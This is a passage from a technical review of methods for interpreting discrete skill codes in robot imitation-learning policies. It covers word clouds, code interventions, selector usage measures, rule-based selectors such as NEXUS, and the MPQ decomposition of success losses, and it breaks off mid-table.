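### Instructions with several jobs

Crediting every word to every code causes a bigger problem when an instruction contains more than one job. Suppose a robot is given "close drawer and turn faucet right" and uses one code for the drawer and another for the faucet. Both codes get credit for all six words. If the two jobs always appear together, the two codes' columns will be identical, and only instructions that contain one job without the other can separate them.

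Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their plots are noisy because they don't know which words correspond to which code. The problem is worse for BossLevel, where one example instruction combines four tasks: picking up a key, picking up a purple key, opening a door and picking up a ball. The 100-code map is therefore weaker evidence about individual skills than the LOReL map.

Chen and colleagues drew word clouds for their model, DASL, from instructions, most of which combine several jobs. They match code 1 to "turn faucet right" and argue that it can reassemble a fragmented word, because its cloud contains all three pieces that the language encoder splits "faucet" into. But if they counted words as Garg and colleagues did, all three pieces would count toward any code used with that instruction, so their appearing together would reflect the counting method rather than an ability of the skill.

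### Sharp maps without meaningful skills

A sharp map, like high mutual information, can appear regardless of what the skills do, as long as the selector receives the instruction. If we tabulated a trained selector's choices over recorded observations, the table would stay the same even after we replaced the skill policy with one that ignores the code.

LISA may provide an example. Garg and colleagues label code 4 "turn faucet left", but LISA never completed that task in 10 runs with camera images. The label may come from the version with state observations, or code 4 may work when run alone, but the word cloud doesn't show whether either is true.

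A better experiment in the same paper tests whether the selector responds to the instruction or the scene. LISA might pick code 14, the drawer-closing code, just because the drawer is open, so the researchers started every episode with the drawer wide open and changed only the instruction. They ran each instruction 20 times. LISA picked code 14 in all 60 runs of "close drawer", "close container" and "push drawer". It picked code 14 in none of the 240 runs of twelve other instructions, eight about moving the drawer in other ways and four about closing or pushing a mug or tap. Since the scene was the same, the instruction must explain the difference.

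LISA could not carry out "push container", although "push" and "container" had each worked in another pairing. The selector or the skill policy therefore seems to depend on particular combinations of words. The researchers didn't test whether the selector still picks code 14 when the drawer starts closed.

### Comparing the maps of two models

Chen and colleagues show DASL's LOReL maps next to maps from their own run of LISA, which collapsed. LISA's bright cells are concentrated in a few of the 20 columns, while DASL's are spread over more of them.

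This is good evidence that DASL uses more of its codebook. Chen and colleagues also argue that the sparse pattern suggests separate, meaningful skills. That is harder to support, because several of the 14 codes they count as distinct skills could do the same job, and the maps would not show it.

A selector that uses more codes doesn't necessarily perform better. Garg and colleagues replaced LISA's selector on BossLevel with a simpler network that takes only the current state as input, not the history. The new model used fewer codes, but its success rate was 46%, compared with 47% for the original.

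### Usage by task

Comparing code usage across tasks avoids having to match codes to words. Chen and colleagues plot how often DASL picks each code for "close drawer and turn faucet right" and for each of the two tasks alone. The distribution for the combined task is close to the average of the other two, which they take as evidence that DASL combines the skills for the single tasks.

However, an average doesn't show order. A robot could do the jobs in the right order, in reverse order, or only one per episode, and all three could produce the same plot. With state observations, DASL completed fewer than a quarter of the LOReL tasks, most of which were combined tasks, so picking a plausible mix of codes is not enough to complete a task.

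The plot also conflicts with the word clouds. Both describe DASL with state observations, but code 1, which corresponds to turning the tap right in the word clouds, is among the codes Chen and colleagues call irrelevant to the combined task. The two figures most likely come from different training runs or number the codes differently. A code's name applies only to the trained model the code came from.

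### Sequences over time

Listing the codes in order shows their timing, which a usage plot leaves out. In one episode with the instruction "turn faucet right and close drawer", DASL picked codes 16, 16, 4, 9, 1, 1 and 6. Chen and colleagues write that the code changes correspond directly to the robot's move from the faucet to the drawer.

But the code changes four times in this sequence of seven choices, and the robot changes jobs only once. If the job change fell at random between two of the choices, it would coincide with a code change four times out of six. In the researchers' other example, the robot opens a drawer and moves a mug with the codes 0, 18 and 12. The code changes at every step, so the job change must coincide with a code change.

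A stronger test would use many episodes and compare when the code changes with when the drawer starts to move. Reversing the instruction would also help. LOReL's combined tasks include the same two jobs in both orders, and the codes for the tap and the drawer should swap places when the order is reversed. This test would not work for LOKI, the system by Zhu and colleagues, because a fixed script determines the order of its skills.

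Similar plots appear in work on mixtures of experts, which are models with several subnetworks and a router that sets the weight of each. *Semantically Structured Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Robotic Manipulation* (2026) plots a robot policy's router probabilities over time and describes them as consistent and interpretable. The two tasks shown are putting a box of cream cheese in a basket and doing the same with butter. Both require almost the same movements, so a router that responded only to the time since the start could produce similar plots for both.

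### How certain the selector was

A selector that uses all of its codes overall may be certain of each choice or undecided every time. *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026) measures the two separately. For weights a_1, …, a_M over M experts, it defines

H(a) = −Σ_m a_m log a_m / log M

U(a) = (M^H(a) − 1) / (M − 1).

U is 0 when one expert gets all the weight and 1 when all experts get equal weight. Local usage is the average of U over the inputs. Global usage is U computed from the average weights over all inputs.

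The same measures work for a selector's probabilities. The table compares three selectors with two skills, "fetch" and "open". The first two selectors give "fetch" the higher probability in half of the states and "open" the higher probability in the other half. The third always gives both skills equal probability.

| Probabilities in each state | Local usage | Global usage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0% | 100% |
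| 0.8 and 0.2 | 65% | 100% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

A bar chart of overall usage would look the same for all three. LISA's local usage is always 0%, even when its choice between two codes is close.

High global usage may result from the training objective. *Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs* (2026) describes robot policies in which each expert is supposed to act as a skill. The training loss includes a load-balancing term that discourages the router from relying on only a few experts. If the router then uses the experts about equally, that may be weak evidence of how many skills the task needs.

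Descriptions of these distributions can also mislead without a point of comparison. Li and colleagues, whose STAR model picks a coarse code and then a finer one, call the distribution of finer codes after coarse code 3 "highly concentrated". The most likely finer code has a probability of 0.286, so someone who always guessed it would be wrong 71% of the time. A maximum of 0.286 also means the entropy is at least 1.9 bits, close to the 2 bits of an even choice among four codes. It would also help to know how common that finer code is overall, because it might be just as likely after other coarse codes.

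Even a completely certain choice can be wrong. A selector that always picks "fetch", even when the robot already has the key, has an entropy of 0 bits. A selector that picks evenly between two equally short routes to the door has an entropy of 1 bit, though both choices are good.

Conversely, a pattern can be strong in every state but disappear in the overall counts. *Iterative Option Discovery for Planning, by Planning* (2023) tested five learned options in a game with four buttons, running each option 1,000 times from each of several states and recording the first button it reached. No option consistently reached the same button first across all states, but within a given state, the option was strongly associated with the button reached first. A code with no clear pattern in the overall counts may therefore still be meaningful, because its effect may depend on the state.

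### Selectors written as rules

None of these displays explains why the selector picked a code. One solution is to write the selector as readable rules. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system called NEXUS. Because NEXUS uses reinforcement learning rather than imitation, it is evidence about how a readable selector can work, but not about what a selector learns from demonstrations.

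NEXUS receives a list of objects and their positions instead of raw images. Each skill is a neural network with its own reward function, and the selector chooses a skill again at every step. In the game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, the rules are:

1. If oxygen is low or the submarine has collected all the divers, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue the diver.
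4. Otherwise, fight.

Because these rules are the selector, they faithfully explain each choice of skill, but not how the skill's network then steers the submarine. Emunds and colleagues count an average of 3 condition checks per decision for NEXUS, compared with 23.56 for NUDGE, an earlier system whose rules choose individual movements. The comparison understates NEXUS's complexity because it leaves out the neural networks that choose its movements. It also counts "an enemy is close" as one check, although that check depends on a distance threshold that someone had to set.

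The researchers also tested a fully neural selector and a mixed version, in which rules determine which skills are allowed and a neural network picks the one of these with the highest expected reward. The table gives average game scores and, for Kangaroo, a measure of progress through the level. The ranges are standard deviations over six training runs.

| Selector | Seaquest | Seaquest, no enemies | Kangaroo | Kangaroo progress |
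|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 2,101 ± 615 | 0 | 1,889 ± 1,771 | 71% |
| Rules | 2,229 ± 173 | 9,417 ± 4,363 | 1,030 ± 553 | 84% |
| Mixed | 2,186 ± 1,000 | 2,483 ± 1,608 | 909 ± 519 | 86% |

The rules did not hurt performance in Seaquest, and they helped greatly when the researchers removed the enemies after training. In Kangaroo, agents with rules got further through the level but scored fewer points. The difference in points is uncertain because the neural selector's score varied so much between runs.

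The mixed version shows why a skill's usage should be measured as a share of the steps where the rules allowed it. In Seaquest, the selector chose to surface in 70% of those steps. Surfacing looks unimportant as a share of all steps, at 7%, because the rules allowed it in only about 10% of them. The selector chose to rescue divers more often overall, in 20% of steps, but in only 30% of the steps where it could. An imitation model without such rules has no list of allowed skills, so an observer would have to work out separately when a skill was a real alternative.

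The rules explain only part of the mixed selector's choices. In one example, the agent fights a nearby enemy when a diver is also available. Emunds and colleagues suggest this is probably because the diver is near the enemy, but they have to guess because a neural network made the final choice. When they replaced that network with random picks from the allowed skills, scores fell in both games. But the random version had to keep each skill for at least 20 steps, so some of the drop may come from reacting too slowly.

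Readable selectors also take work. A language model drafted the Seaquest and Kangaroo rules and rewards from the game manuals, but the researchers had to adjust thresholds, reorder rules and rebalance rewards. The system also needs accurate information about objects. When the researchers added errors to the object data only after training, every method lost much of its Seaquest score, though agents with rules still rescued fairly many divers. Emunds and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people understand the agents better. Applying the idea to imitation would require learning rules that match the demonstrators' choices, which this work does not attempt.

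### The same skills in many agents

In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) trained many selectors on the same skills, because a map of one selector's choices can't show whether a skill has a regular role or the selector settled on it by chance. They posted the paper in April 2026, but the work dates from 2018 to 2021. They fitted the skills to demonstrations from agents that had already solved similar tasks, but trained the selectors by reinforcement learning, so the selectors' choices are not imitations of the demonstrations.

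The task was to make a hammer in a small grid world by gathering wood and stone and turning them into a handle and a head. The researchers learned one set of four skills, then trained many agents from scratch to use it. They described each agent's final run by its sequence of events, such as picking up stone or making the head. To compare similar runs, they took 100 agents whose final runs had the most common sequence and counted how many were using each skill at every time step.

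Almost 60 of the 100 agents started with skill 4. Most then moved on to skill 1 or 2, which seemed to correspond to two equally good routes. Skill 3 appeared mostly towards the end, when agents also often chose individual movements instead of a skill. If the skills had been equally useful everywhere, each should have been about as common at every step.

Separately trained selectors came to use the skills in similar ways, which is better evidence of regular roles than one agent's map. But part of the agreement comes from keeping only runs with the same sequence of events. Also, more than 40 agents did not start with skill 4, so even a well-established role was not essential to solving the task.

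The agreement also depended on keeping the same four skills. When Vereecken and colleagues relearned the skills with different random seeds, the skills' behavior and their pattern of use over time were both quite different. The most common sequence of events also changed, although it was still an optimal way to make the hammer.

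## What each skill does when run alone

Counting the selector's choices shows when it uses a code, but not what the robot does under that code. To find out, an observer can override the selector, choose a code by hand and run the skill policy. This is called a code intervention.

In ordinary runs, a skill policy that closes the drawer under code 14 might be responding to the open drawer rather than the code. The observer can separate the two explanations by intervening to run code 14, or any other code, in situations where the selector would have chosen differently.

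The simplest intervention is to hold one code fixed for a whole episode. The observer can also switch codes midway to see whether the robot changes its behavior, or replay one code from many starting states to see whether its effect depends on where the robot starts.

### LISA's code 14

Garg and colleagues tried the first kind of intervention on LISA's simulated robot arm. They switched off the selector and gave the skill policy code 14 throughout the episode. The code's word cloud had suggested closing the drawer, and the arm closed it. The researchers report "a high degree of success" across several starting scenes and random seeds, but they give no success rate or number of runs, only a word cloud and a series of images of the arm.

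The paper's appendix also illustrates code 4, labelled "turn faucet left", and code 15, labelled "move white mug right", in the same way. It gives no success rates for these either, and does not report whether any code failed the test. LISA had 20 codes on this benchmark, so most of the library is not covered.

Counting outcomes is especially important for code 15, because its label might describe a real skill or might mix words from two tasks that use the same code. The six standard test tasks include moving the black mug right and the white mug down, but not moving the white mug right, and LISA showed no sign of combining other mug movements to do it. Recording which mug moved, and in which direction, over many runs would show which explanation is correct.

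The result for code 14 is believable, but the test was easy. LISA normally keeps a code for 10 steps, and a standard episode lasts 20. If the selector picks code 14 twice in a row for the instruction to close the drawer, holding the code by hand produces the same behaviour as an ordinary run. LISA with camera images already closed the drawer in all 10 ordinary runs.

The test also lacks a control showing how often the arm closes the drawer under LISA's other codes. If it often does, code 14 explains less of the result. The flat transformer in the same study closed the drawer in only 10% of runs, so not every network does this by default, but LISA's other codes still might. Running them from the same starting scenes would show how much code 14 adds.

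### Swapping codes by hand

Garg and colleagues also tried choosing the codes themselves instead of using the selector. For the instruction "close drawer and turn faucet right", they used the word clouds to pick code 14 for the drawer and code 2 for the faucet, and ran each for 20 steps.

The appendix shows one success and one failure. In the failure, the arm closed the drawer under code 14, then pulled it open again under code 2 while trying to turn the tap. The researchers say that planning by hand works less well than the trained selector, but again they give no success rate. They explain that a skill depends on the robot's trajectory as well as on language, and a person reading word clouds sees only the language.

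This failure is more informative than the success with code 14. "Turn faucet right" may be a good name for code 2 when the arm starts in its usual position, but a reader couldn't tell from the name that the arm might drag the drawer along if it starts at the handle. LISA's skill policy also receives up to 10 past states, so just after the swap it was running code 2 with a history that code 14 had produced, a combination that may have been rare in training.

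### One code from many starting points

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Skills*, Qiao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) replayed codes from different positions. Their system, DDS, learns a codebook and a skill policy by imitating recorded behaviour, then trains a selector using rewards. The tests used four codes, each normally lasting 10 steps.

In one environment, a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze. Qiao and colleagues ran each code from several starting points and plotted the robot's paths. The paths differed between codes, but the same code could also produce completely different behaviour from different starting points. In another environment, a hopping robot moved smoothly under one code and more aggressively under another.

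The researchers conclude from these pictures that codes are easier to interpret than continuous skills, and they also say that discrete skills can each have a distinct meaning. The pictures do show that the codes affect movement, but a code whose behaviour changes completely with position is hard to name from a few paths.

A code that produces different movements in different places may still have one consistent purpose. For example, a code that sends a robot toward the exit of a maze moves it east from one room and north from another. The code would look inconsistent to an observer who recorded only the robot's direction, but not to one who recorded its destination. Whether a code seems to have a meaning therefore depends partly on which outcomes the observer records.

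One code seemed able to complete the whole maze on its own, but Qiao and colleagues say that replaying a single code has a relatively low success rate. They give no figure. DDS succeeded 79.3% of the time in the large maze when a selector chose among four codes of the same size, so switching between codes probably accounted for much of its success.

### A table of codes against outcomes

A fuller test would run every code from the same set of starting states and count the outcomes. In a simulator, the observer can save a state and return to it, so any difference in outcomes between two codes comes from the codes, not the scene.

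Each outcome needs a physical definition, written down before the runs. For example, *Imitation Learning via Discrete and Rhythmic Primitive Composition* (2026) reports separate success rates for robot sub-tasks such as pressing, sliding and wiping, and counts a press only if the robot triggers the button. The researchers created 50 scenes for each task and kept 10 of them for evaluation. They had labelled the sub-tasks in advance, so they knew which outcome to look for. A discovered code comes without a label, so the observer has to either record many outcomes or choose a name beforehand and test it.

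The table should also include side effects. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that learned skills are often entangled, meaning that one skill variable influences many objects. An observer who recorded only the tap in LISA's failed plan would have missed the reopened drawer.

For each control run, a code is drawn at random from the library and held for the same length of time. The table below uses invented numbers to show possible results for an arm with a half-open drawer and a tap. Each row gives the percentage of 50 runs in which each outcome occurred.

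| Code held | Arm starts near | Drawer closes | Drawer opens | Tap turns right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | tap | 90 | 0 | 4 |
| Code 1 | drawer | 94 | 0 | 2 |
| Code 2 | tap | 2 | 4 | 88 |
| Code 2 | drawer | 2 | 70 | 12 |
| Random | tap | 30 | 2 | 20 |
| Random | drawer | 44 | 10 | 4 |

Code 1's only effect is to close the drawer, which it does from either position. It succeeds 92% of the time on average, but random codes close the drawer 37% of the time, so choosing code 1 adds 55 percentage points.

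Code 2 turns the tap if the arm starts near it and usually opens the drawer if the arm starts near the drawer. It is fairly reliable at turning the tap from the first position, but averaging over both positions would give a 50% success rate and make it look like an unreliable tap skill. A clumsier but more accurate name would be "turn the tap when close to it, otherwise pull what is at hand".

A short streak of successes is weak evidence that a skill is reliable, because a skill that works 74% of the time will still succeed in ten runs out of ten about one time in 20. Repeating the test with different training seeds instead shows whether the training method regularly produces such skills. Code numbers have no fixed meaning across trained models, so the observer has to build a separate table for each model.

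### When an intervention leaves familiar territory

Zhu and colleagues explain that a skill policy normally runs until a fixed time step or a stop signal. Holding its code past that point can therefore take the robot into states where that code never occurred in the training data.

Suppose code 1 closes the drawer in 12 steps, but the observer keeps the code active for 40. During the last 28 steps, the arm might press on the closed drawer, drift away or knock over a mug. Knocking over the mug would be little evidence of what the arm does in a normal episode, because the selector would already have switched to another skill.

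One remedy is to keep two sets of results. In the first, runs start from states where the selector chose the code, and each run stops after the code's usual duration. These runs test whether the name explains ordinary behaviour. In the second, runs start from other states and last longer, which shows what might happen if someone combined the skills in a new way or the selector made a mistake. In both sets, the observer can record how far each visited state is from the nearest state where the code was active during training. A large distance is a reason not to treat the result as typical.

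Even a name based on ordinary runs can be wrong for some tasks. If the selector uses code 2 near the tap 98% of the time and near the drawer 2% of the time, the code turns the tap in about 86% of its ordinary uses, so "turn the tap" seems a good name. But in a task that requires closing the drawer first, the arm might always be near the drawer when code 2 starts, and the code would then turn the tap only 12% of the time.

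Random sampling can miss such cases. If an unusual starting state comes up 1% of the time, 50 randomly chosen starts have a 61% chance of not including it. An observer who cares about rare failures has to create those states deliberately.

### Three measures from a model of human skill

*Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (Schrum, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses three summary measures that could make a table with 20 codes and dozens of outcomes easier to read. In SAIL, the paper's model, skill means how good a person is at various aspects of racing or baseball. The researchers distinguish this from the reusable action primitives of robotics, so their measures may carry over to skill libraries but their findings do not.

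SAIL represents each driver with a vector divided into slices, one for each of six abilities, such as vehicle handling and gaze control. It predicts how the person drives by blending examples of novice and expert driving. During some training steps, it replaces one slice with the same slice from another driver's vector and must predict behaviour that matches the second driver's score on that ability. The swap is meant to make each slice control its own part of the behaviour.

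Schrum and colleagues describe the measures in words. One way to write them for slice k is:

Alignment ratio = (average P(k,m) over intended metrics m) / (average P(k,m) over the other metrics)

Targeted change index = Σ_{f in F_k} |Δ_k f| / Σ_{all f} |Δ_k f|

Relative influence ratio = |Δ_k f_k| / (average of |Δ_j f_k| over the other slices j)

P(k,m) measures how well slice k predicts metric m, such as a test score. Δ_k f is the change in behavioural feature f when the researchers alter slice k. F_k is the set of features that slice k should affect, and f_k is one of them. Averaging over the slices gives the model's score.

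In a table with codes as rows and outcomes as columns, the targeted change index compares values within a row to measure how much of a code's effect falls on the intended outcome. The relative influence ratio compares values within a column to measure whether a code affects that outcome more than other codes do. The alignment ratio requires no intervention, so it is closer to the word maps. It can be high when a code predicts an outcome without causing it.

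Code 2 in the invented table shows why the row and column measures can disagree. If we treat turning the tap as its intended effect and measure changes from the random-code control, the code changes the three outcomes by 28, 2 and 68 points near the tap, so its targeted change index is 68/98, or 0.69. Near the drawer, the changes are 42, 60 and 8 points, and the index falls to 0.07. But the relative influence ratio, compared with code 1, is similar in both places, at 68/16 = 4.25 near the tap and 8/2 = 4 near the drawer. Code 2 affects the tap more than code 1 does in both places, even though near the drawer it mostly changes other outcomes. The second ratio is also unreliable, because code 1's change of two points represents a single run out of 50.

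The next table gives SAIL's results with and without swaps during training. Standard errors are in brackets. The racing data came from 95 people in a driving simulator. The baseball data came from 13 players, and the researchers added artificial examples.

| Measure | Racing, with swaps | Racing, without | Baseball, with swaps | Baseball, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment ratio | 3.25 (0.79) | 1.24 (0.08) | 0.76 (0.03) | 0.42 (0.02) |
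| Targeted change index | 0.93 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.10) | 0.15 (0.02) | 0.14 (0.01) |
| Relative influence ratio | 2.11 (0.46) | 1.76 (0.19) | 1.24 (0.05) | 1.13 (0.18) |

Schrum and colleagues write that removing the swaps substantially reduces all three measures. The alignment ratio clearly falls, but the differences in the other two are small compared with their standard errors. Only those two measures involve changing a slice, so the evidence that swap training makes interventions more selective is weak.

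The researchers also combine the measures into one score, which for racing drops from 3.0 to 1.37 without swaps. To compute it, they rescale each measure so that the worst method scores 0 and the best scores 1. This can greatly exaggerate small differences. In baseball, all seven methods had a targeted change index between 0.128 and 0.146, but the rescaling stretches that range to a full point. If the alignment ratio has the form above, SAIL's baseball ratio of 0.76, the best of the seven, means that its slices predicted the wrong metrics better than the right ones.

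These measures would test a robot's skills more directly, because changing a robot's code changes what the robot does, while changing a slice in SAIL changes only a forecast of how someone would drive. But Schrum and colleagues knew from coaches and earlier research which abilities to look for and how to measure them. A discovered code has no intended outcome until someone names it, so the measures would test the name as much as the code.

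### Recovering a reward instead of a policy

Running a skill shows what the robot does, but may not show why. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses this by looking for a reward function, a score for each state and action, that would make the recorded behaviour a sensible choice. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) applies this to demonstrations in which the goal changes along the way. Its method, PRISM, learns one reward function for each of K intentions.

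Each reward r implies a policy. PRISM computes the long-term value Q of each action and assumes that the demonstrator prefers actions with higher values:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) max_{a′} Q(s′,a′)

π_r(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_{a′} exp Q(s,a′)

P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to s′, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A recurrent network reads the recording and gives each intention k a weight f_k at every step. PRISM then combines this weight with how well the intention explains the recorded action:

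p(k) = f_k π_k(a|s) / Σ_j f_j π_j(a|s)

This is the same calculation that gave a 95% probability of fetching when the key-and-door robot moved left. PRISM uses these probabilities to update the network and each reward function, then repeats the process.

A reward function can predict behaviour in conditions that the recordings do not cover, because it describes what the demonstrator's movement was for. Suppose the "fetch" skill moves left with probability 0.9, which fits a value for left 2.2 higher than for right. Someone then builds a wall that makes the left-hand route to the key much longer. The skill policy may keep moving left, since it describes only how the demonstrator usually moved. We can recompute the values from the reward function and a description of the new layout. If left is now worth 1 less than right, the predicted probability of moving left falls to 0.27.

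Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, as Sheng and colleagues acknowledge. If the key was always on the left, a reward for reaching the key and a reward for reaching the left wall may explain the recordings equally well. A reward function also doesn't show whether a robot can carry out the task, which running the skill tests directly. An arm may approach a drawer correctly and still fail to close it.

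Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM in a small grid world where the true intentions were known. An agent headed for a goal but became more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier. The average error in PRISM's estimated values was 2.40 for the goal and 5.60 for giving up. A method with only one reward function had errors of 2.06 and 6.74, so PRISM was more accurate only for giving up. Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error on both, which is inconsistent with their table.

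The researchers then used recordings of ten thirsty mice in a dark maze, where water was available at one end point at most once every 90 seconds. With three intentions, PRISM found reward functions that correspond to seeking water, returning home and exploring. Changes of intention coincided with visits to the water and the entrance, which makes these names more convincing than a reward map alone would. Two earlier methods had found the same three modes.

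In recordings of people operating a robot arm, four intentions roughly matched approaching or leaving an object, grasping, carrying and idling. The evidence for these names is a set of example recordings. The fit to held-out data kept improving up to six intentions, the most the researchers tried, but they showed four because the segments became too short to name at five or more. The number of named intentions therefore partly reflects which segments people could interpret.

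PRISM's fit to held-out data may also be overstated. In these experiments, the recurrent network receives the current action along with the state. If the researchers used its weights to score how well PRISM predicts that same action, the prediction relied on the action itself, and the score would be too high. This would not invalidate the reward functions, but it would make comparisons with other methods less meaningful.

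PRISM also requires a finite list of states and a model of how actions lead from one state to another. For the robot recordings, the researchers grouped camera images into 2,048 states and movements into 32 actions, which loses detail that precise manipulation needs. The reward functions describe the people who operated the arm, not a network trained to copy them. To study a learned skill this way, one could hold its code fixed, record many runs and infer a reward function from them. However, the behavior of a skill policy that imitates movements may not fit any goal consistently enough for a reward function to describe it.

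## Separating the vocabulary, the choice and the execution

When a robot with a skill library fails at a task, the library may lack a suitable movement, the selector may have picked the wrong one, or the robot may have carried out the right one badly. Running one code at a time can expose a bad skill, but it doesn't show how much each kind of error contributes to failures in ordinary use. The overall success rate doesn't either, because it combines all three.

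In *What Does a Skill Vocabulary Cost?*, Li, Blank and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of the vocabulary, the choice and the execution separately. Their method, Movement Prototype Quantization (MPQ), takes the library out of the network and applies it to the movements of a policy that already works. For two of the three selectors they analysed, nearly all of the drop in success came from the continuous adjustments that fit a chosen movement to the situation. The third selector lost almost nothing.

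### Why learned codebooks resist the split

Many recent policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of movements, and execute some or all of it before the next observation. In codebook models, a learned decoder usually turns the codes into the chunk, which makes errors hard to trace.

VQ-BeT, from Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions*, uses residual vector quantization with a coarse (primary) and a finer (secondary) codebook. A decoder ψ turns the sum of the two chosen vectors into actions, and another network adds an offset based on the observation o:

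action = ψ(e_primary + e_secondary) + offset(o)

With 8 to 16 entries per codebook, there are only 64 to 256 combinations, so an observer can decode and plot each one. But the plot leaves out the offset, which has no size limit. Lee and colleagues found that the offset was "quite important" for performance.

They also enlarged each codebook from 16 to 256 entries in a simulated kitchen. Their wording is ambiguous, but the model's accuracy at predicting the full pair of codes seems to have fallen to about 8% of its earlier level. The robot still completed an average of 3.61 of four requested tasks, compared with 3.78 before. Predicting the wrong code often did little harm, probably because many of the new codes stand for nearly identical movements. The offset may also have made up for some of the errors.

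*QueST* (Mete, Xue and colleagues, 2024) has no offset, and its decoder doesn't see the scene. The model encodes 32 actions as a sequence of eight codes. It produces each code by rounding four numbers to 8, 5, 5 and 5 allowed levels, which gives 8 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 possible values, rather than by learning codebook vectors. The eight codes fully determine the movement, so a log of them would record all of it.

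However, Mete and colleagues say that a code has meaning only as part of a sequence, and there are 10²⁴ possible sequences. As evidence that sequences are meaningful, they present a two-dimensional map in which similar movements from different tasks, such as approaching or placing an object, lie close together. The map shows that similar movements get similar codes, but it doesn't give an observer a list of skills to name.

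QueST's results also depend on the decoder. Its normal decoder can use all eight codes at every step. Replacing it with a conventional one, with the same number of codes available, lowered success on new tasks after five demonstrations from 68.8% to 45.4%. The codes may have changed too, because the encoder and decoder train together. Letting the decoder see the scene lowered success on 90 familiar tasks from 88.6% to 81.9%. The researchers suggest that the decoder then relied more on the scene and that this made the codes worse.

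One could try to measure how much QueST's vocabulary reduces success by encoding and decoding a good policy's movements and seeing how much its success drops. Li and colleagues tried this, but QueST's encoder requires 32 steps and one of their policies predicts 20. Stretching the chunks to fit cut that policy's success from 79.9% to 28.2%, even without encoding them. If the lengths had matched, a drop could still come from either the codes or the decoder. The same ambiguity applies to VQ-BeT, which also has the offset.

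### A library of real movements

MPQ needs no learned decoder because every element of its library is a movement from a demonstration. For LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated household tasks, Li and colleagues built the library as follows:

1. They cut the demonstrations into 118,525 overlapping segments of 20 steps, or about one second each.
2. They described each segment as a smooth curve with ten control points, called a B-spline. A fixed formula turns the control points back into a movement.
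3. They rotated each curve about the vertical axis so that its overall horizontal movement pointed in a standard direction. Reaching left and reaching right can then match the same element, but lifting and pushing remain different.
4. They grouped the curves into 256 clusters and kept the real segment closest to the centre of each. The centre itself might blend two good movements into a bad one.
5. They gave each element a tolerance τ, the distance within which 75% of its cluster's members lie.

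The resulting elements, which the researchers call movement prototypes, include a reach, a transport with the gripper closed and a near-idle motion. Each is much shorter than a skill such as "close the drawer".

The trained policy then runs as usual. Each time it predicts a chunk C, MPQ finds the nearest element, rotates it to match the direction of the prediction, and moves it towards the prediction by a limited amount. If P is the rotated element and e = C − P is the remaining gap, the robot executes

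C_exec = P + e · min(1, βτ/‖e‖)

where ‖e‖ is the size of the gap, measured between the two trajectories, and β sets how much correction to allow. The standard value of β is 0.5.

Suppose an element has a tolerance of 0.8, so the correction can be at most 0.4. If the gap between the element and the policy's prediction is 1.2, the executed movement lies a third of the way from the element to the prediction. If the gap is 0.3, the correction closes it and the arm follows the prediction. The element's name then roughly describes the movement, but the element has had no effect on it.

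In tests with one policy, the limit applied to 88% of chunks. A typical chunk's total commanded displacement was 39 cm, and it differed from the element's by 7 cm. The arm covers only about a fifth of these distances.

The limit distinguishes MPQ from designs such as the one in *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In that design, a selector picks a coarse movement from a small codebook, and a second network adds a correction of any size. The system averaged 72% success on 18 simulated tasks, compared with 51% for the best earlier methods. But if the selector picked a movement that passes an obstacle on the left, the architecture would allow the correction to send the hand to the right. Training discourages this, because the network learns to correct each coarse movement towards recorded movements of the same kind, but does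 not rule it out in new situations.

### What the library costs a working policy

The three-way split makes sense only if adding MPQ does not make a good policy worse. Li and colleagues tested six kinds of policy, including a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters. Over 13 combinations of policy and benchmark, adding MPQ changed success by an average of +0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to +1.9. Repeated tests of the same system differed by up to 3.5 points, so any average drop in success is too small to detect.

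Among the policies tested, QueST lost 2.1 points on LIBERO-90 and VQ-BeT lost 1.3. MPQ replaced the movements their decoders produced, so these losses do not measure how much their own codebooks lower performance.

The small drop in success also depends on how many steps MPQ matches. When MPQ matched QueST's full 32-step chunks, success dropped by 13.5 points. The robot executes only the first eight steps before predicting again, so much of what MPQ matched was movement the robot would never make. Passing only the first 20 steps to MPQ reduced the drop to 2.1 points.

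On a real robot arm that stacked cylinders on coloured cubes, the original policy succeeded in all 15 attempts and the version with MPQ in 13. Both failures were missed grasps. The difference isn't statistically significant, but 15 attempts per policy could reveal only a large effect.

### The three-way split

Li and colleagues then compared three working policies, which they call references, with selectors built from them. One reference, ACT, predicts a chunk directly. The other two, a flow-matching transformer and Diffusion Policy, generate chunks from random noise. Each selector keeps its reference's trained image and state encoder but has new networks that choose a library element, rotate it and correct it.

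If SR is the success rate, π the reference and L the complete selector, then

SR(π) − SR(L) = [SR(π) − SR_ref] + [SR_ref − SR(L_idx)] + [SR(L_idx) − SR(L)]

SR_ref is the success rate of the reference with MPQ. L_idx is a hybrid that uses the selector's choice of element but the reference's rotation and correction. The three brackets are the losses from quantization (having only a finite library), selection (choosing the element) and execution (rotating and correcting it). They sum to the total because the intermediate terms cancel.

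The table gives the success rates in percent on LIBERO-90, averaged over three training runs.

| System | ACT | Flow matching | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference alone | 78.8 | 81.9 | 91.7 |
| Reference with MPQ | 80.2 | 83.4 | 92.9 |
| Selector's choice, reference's rotation and correction | 79.3 | 83.0 | 92.4 |
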